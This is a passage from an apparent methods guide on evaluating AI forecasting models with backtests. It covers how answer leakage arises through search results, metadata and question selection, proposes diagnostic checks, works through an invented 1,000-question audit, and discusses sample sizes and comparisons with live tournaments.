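|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% for saved results comes mostly from the judge's false alarms and answers that were already public. The comparison adds to the evidence from El Lahib and colleagues because the same queries ran before and after the questions settled.

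Saved search results limit a model to what somebody searched for at the time, and they make its score depend on one search service. Gemini's score varied by up to 0.043 depending on which service's results it read, which is more than the gap between the four models. Testers therefore need to name the search service as well as the model.

If nobody saved the search results, an independent news archive is the best substitute. Wang and colleagues used 20.1 million news pages captured before their as-of date, and ranked them using word statistics from those pages alone. They also offered live web search, with a language model screening each page without seeing the question or the answer. The screener withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. A review of 3,087 of its decisions at a more careful setting found 14 pages that had passed despite containing information from after the as-of date. The archive,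 which was the less risky source, produced on its own about four fifths of the improvement that the models got from both sources together.

Some testers drop questions for which the archive holds too little evidence. Whoever judges the evidence must not know the answer. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues also have the judge record which answer the evidence supports, so they can later compare it with the outcome. If the evidence almost always supported the correct answer, the tester should suspect that the selection removed questions with surprising outcomes.

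### The model's dates

The tester records each model's stated cutoff, its release date and any built-in instructions. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The instructions matter because they can contain facts from after the cutoff. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

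*ForecastGym* follows the stricter rule of ranking a model only on questions that opened after its release. GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the questions had resolved, so Tao, Li and Fan report its score without ranking it. Without documents, it scored 0.266, worse than always answering 0.5, which suggests that it had not memorized the outcomes. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested also came out after the test's as-of date, so that test relies on the models' stated cutoffs and their poor scores without search.

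A tester who uses questions that resolved before the model's training cutoff needs one of Zhang and Stadie's estimators. Telling the model to forget the outcomes is not an adequate substitute, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* recommends against using such questions at all.

### Four checks before publishing

The tester compares two classifiers that use only question metadata, one given all of it and the other given only the values available on the as-of date. This is a proposed adaptation, for forecasting questions, of a test Ramadan and colleagues ran with hospital codes.

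The question-only baseline gives a small language model the wording of each question and no evidence. Paleka and colleagues published results of 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold, which are useful points of comparison for balanced sets of yes-or-no questions.

One proposed check is to have the model forecast each question twice, once with the deadline shown and once with it removed. The results need careful interpretation because even a forecaster that doesn't exploit leakage benefits from knowing the deadline, since an event is more likely to happen within a year than within a week.

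**Prompts with and without the selection rule.** In this test, also a proposal, the model again forecasts each question twice. One version of the prompt adds that every question had an answer by the collection date. In a clean set, this doesn't help the model forecast, because every question would have had an answer by then whatever happened. If it improves the score, the choice of questions is leaking information about the answers.

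The questions rejected for their late deadlines are useful for testing whether a model can deduce an answer from the fact that a question has already resolved, since in that group the answer is then usually Yes. If telling the model about the backtest raises its forecasts on these questions, it can make the deduction. If telling it then has no effect on the admitted questions, the admission rule has probably worked. If there is no effect on either group, the model may not have made the deduction, or it may have guessed from the start that it was in a backtest.

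The closest published work to this check concerns memory. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of financial backtesting, researchers told models that the current date was in the past. The share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Testers should therefore compare scores rather than rely on a model's reports about its own knowledge.

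### Reading a positive result

| Check | Positive result | Innocent explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata alone | All fields beat the as-of fields | Chance, in a small set | Remove related fields together and repeat |
| Question alone | Score well above the base rate's | Real patterns learned from older questions | Read the questions it gets right with confidence |
| Deadline shown and hidden | Better score with the deadline | More time gives an event more chance | Compare the effect on rejected questions |
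| Told and not told | Better score when told | Any extra sentence can change a model's caution | Try a sentence of equal length with no information |

A positive result from either classifier shows only that a shortcut may exist. The tester should remove it anyway, because another model may find it or learn it in training. The two prompt checks test the model itself, so the change in its score estimates how much the shortcut raises that score.

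Testers who run many checks should expect some false positives. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. Testers should repeat a surprising result on new questions before concluding that a model used leaked information.

### An audit of 1,000 questions

In an invented example, a tester wants to evaluate a model released in June 2025. On 1 July 2025, the tester saves all 1,000 yes-or-no questions open on a platform, along with the market prices and an archive of news. On 15 January 2026, the tester collects the outcomes and includes questions with deadlines up to 31 December 2025.

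| State on 15 January 2026 | Deadline by 31 December | Later deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved Yes | 202 | 54 | 256 |
| Resolved No | 468 | 6 | 474 |
| Overdue, no answer posted | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Still pending | 0 | 235 | 235 |
| Void | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The audit corrects a careless test design in three stages. In that design, the tester downloads the 730 resolved questions and shows the model the platform's current records. The model reads the same archive throughout the audit.

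| Stage | Questions | Yes | Model's score | Score of 1 July prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions, current records | 730 | 35% | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Admitted by deadline | 680 | 30% | 0.156 | 0.168 |
| One question per event | 600 | 30% | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Saved text, no closing dates | 600 | 30% | 0.181 | 0.170 |

At first the model seems to beat the market by about 0.05. The deadline rule then removes 60 questions that resolved early, and the tester looks up the ten overdue answers (two Yes and eight No). These changes help the market most, because traders had sensibly given low probabilities to the events that happened early.

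Next, the tester keeps only the first question posted about each event, which removes 80 near-duplicates. Finally, the tester replaces the current records with the saved text, and the model's score worsens by 0.023. Closing dates in the current records had leaked answers, as the metadata check shows. Of the 180 questions that resolved Yes, 120 closed more than a week before their deadlines. A classifier given the closing dates scores 0.088, while one given only the fields saved on 1 July scores 0.205, barely better than the base rate's 0.210.

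The tester then tells the model that every question already has an answer. On the 60 rejected questions, using the saved text, the model's score improves from 0.52 to 0.20. On the 600 admitted questions, it barely changes, from 0.181 to 0.180. The model can evidently exploit distant deadlines, but it can no longer do so on the admitted questions.

The tester publishes the model's score of 0.181 on 600 questions, alongside 0.170 for the market and 0.210 for the base rate, and the table of all 1,000 questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that studies describe their design and list the leaks that could remain. Here the list would include the model's memory of outcomes, if the developer had updated the model after release, and errors in the recorded answers.

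### How many questions a test needs

The model's average Brier score in the example is 0.011 worse than the market's, but this could be luck. To check, the tester subtracts one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question. Suppose these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 600 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√600, or about 0.006, and the 95% interval for the market's lead runs from about −0.001 to 0.023. Because this interval includes zero, the test can't establish which of the two forecasts better.

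To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / d)²

independent questions.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 |

Detecting a score difference half as large requires four times as many questions. With 144 scored questions, *ForecastGym* could reliably detect a difference of about 0.035, so it could not distinguish three of its models whose scores were within 0.003 of each other. Wang and colleagues compared models with the market on only 54 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 0.057.

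The figure of 0.15 is an assumption, but published results suggest it is reasonable. Bosse and colleagues found that breaking questions into smaller ones improved a model's score from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 questions. The improvement appeared in 94.4% of random resamples, which implies that the per-question score differences had a standard deviation of about 0.13. (They call the improvement significant in their abstract, although it falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold.) Differences between a model and a crowd may vary more than differences between two versions of one system.

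Correlated outcomes raise the requirement. If questions come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the tester has to multiply the number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number of questions needed rises from 441 to 794. Multiple forecasts on the same question are also correlated. *ForecastGym* has 614 combinations of question and date, but Tao, Li and Fan average the scores within each question before calculating intervals.

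Correlation between questions also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who answers every question about American politics in 2025 as if one party were certain to win the 2024 election. If the guess is right, this forecaster probably beats everyone who gave honest probabilities. With enough models on a leaderboard, one is likely to have guessed right. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different as-of dates, so that no single event determines the results in all of them.

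### Comparing with live tests

Live tests avoid leaks from known outcomes because the outcomes don't exist yet. In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and removes questions that turn out to be void. In spring 2026, it chose the ten best bots for the team by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the questions both groups answered could not help a bot get selected.

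In the latest results, for summer 2026, the ten professionals and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie (Wilson). A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

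The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly six points on either side. Either team could be somewhat better, but a gap as large as those of early 2025 is very unlikely. The best individual professionals still have an edge, as they took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots are near parity.

Live tests can still reward copying the market price, as ForecastBench does when it shows forecasters that price. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench's platform questions scored worse than the market price.

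### Using a small live test to check a large backtest

A live test too small to rank models can still expose a badly inflated backtest. Because the two tests use different questions, the tester compares the model's lead over the crowd in each. Suppose the backtest has 2,000 independent questions, the live test has 100, and the standard deviation is again 0.15. The standard error of the difference between the two leads is

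√(0.15²/2,000 + 0.15²/100) = 0.015

The comparison would probably detect an inflation of 0.043 or more, including leaks as large as those that date-filtered search produced in *ForecastGym*. It could easily miss an inflation of 0.02, which would take about 570 live questions to detect.

A proposed method that is more sensitive uses the same questions twice. The tester saves a model's live forecasts, waits for the outcomes, and then has the same version of the model forecast the questions again under backtest conditions. The model's skill and the questions' difficulty haven't changed, so a better score the second time suggests a leak. If the paired differences between the two runs have a standard deviation of 0.08, about 125 questions are enough to detect score inflation of 0.02. The developer has to keep the old version available, and this method can't show whether the backtest's questions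 are representative.

### What backtests do better

Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 287 questions under four sets of search conditions, producing about 9,200 forecasts without waiting for any events to happen. Ye and colleagues point out in *Hindcast* that a tester can choose any past date and repeat the procedure with newer questions whenever a new model comes out.

Repeatability also allows experiments that nobody planned when the questions were open. Tao, Li and Fan replayed the same evidence to Gemini with different kinds of memory. Its average score was 0.228 when it kept notes between forecasts and 0.237 without any memory. Without memory, its forecasts also moved nearly twice as much from one date to the next. A live test could compare these versions only if someone had built all of them beforehand.

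Rankings may also stay correct when a flaw inflates every score equally, as Paleka and colleagues note. This is more plausible when the gaps between models are large. In *ForecastGym*, the order of four closely matched models changed when they read saved results from a different search service, even though no leak was involved. In the audit example, the closing dates improved the model's score by 0.023. If a rival had gained nothing from them, that advantage could have reversed a true gap of 0.01 between the two, but not one of 0.05.
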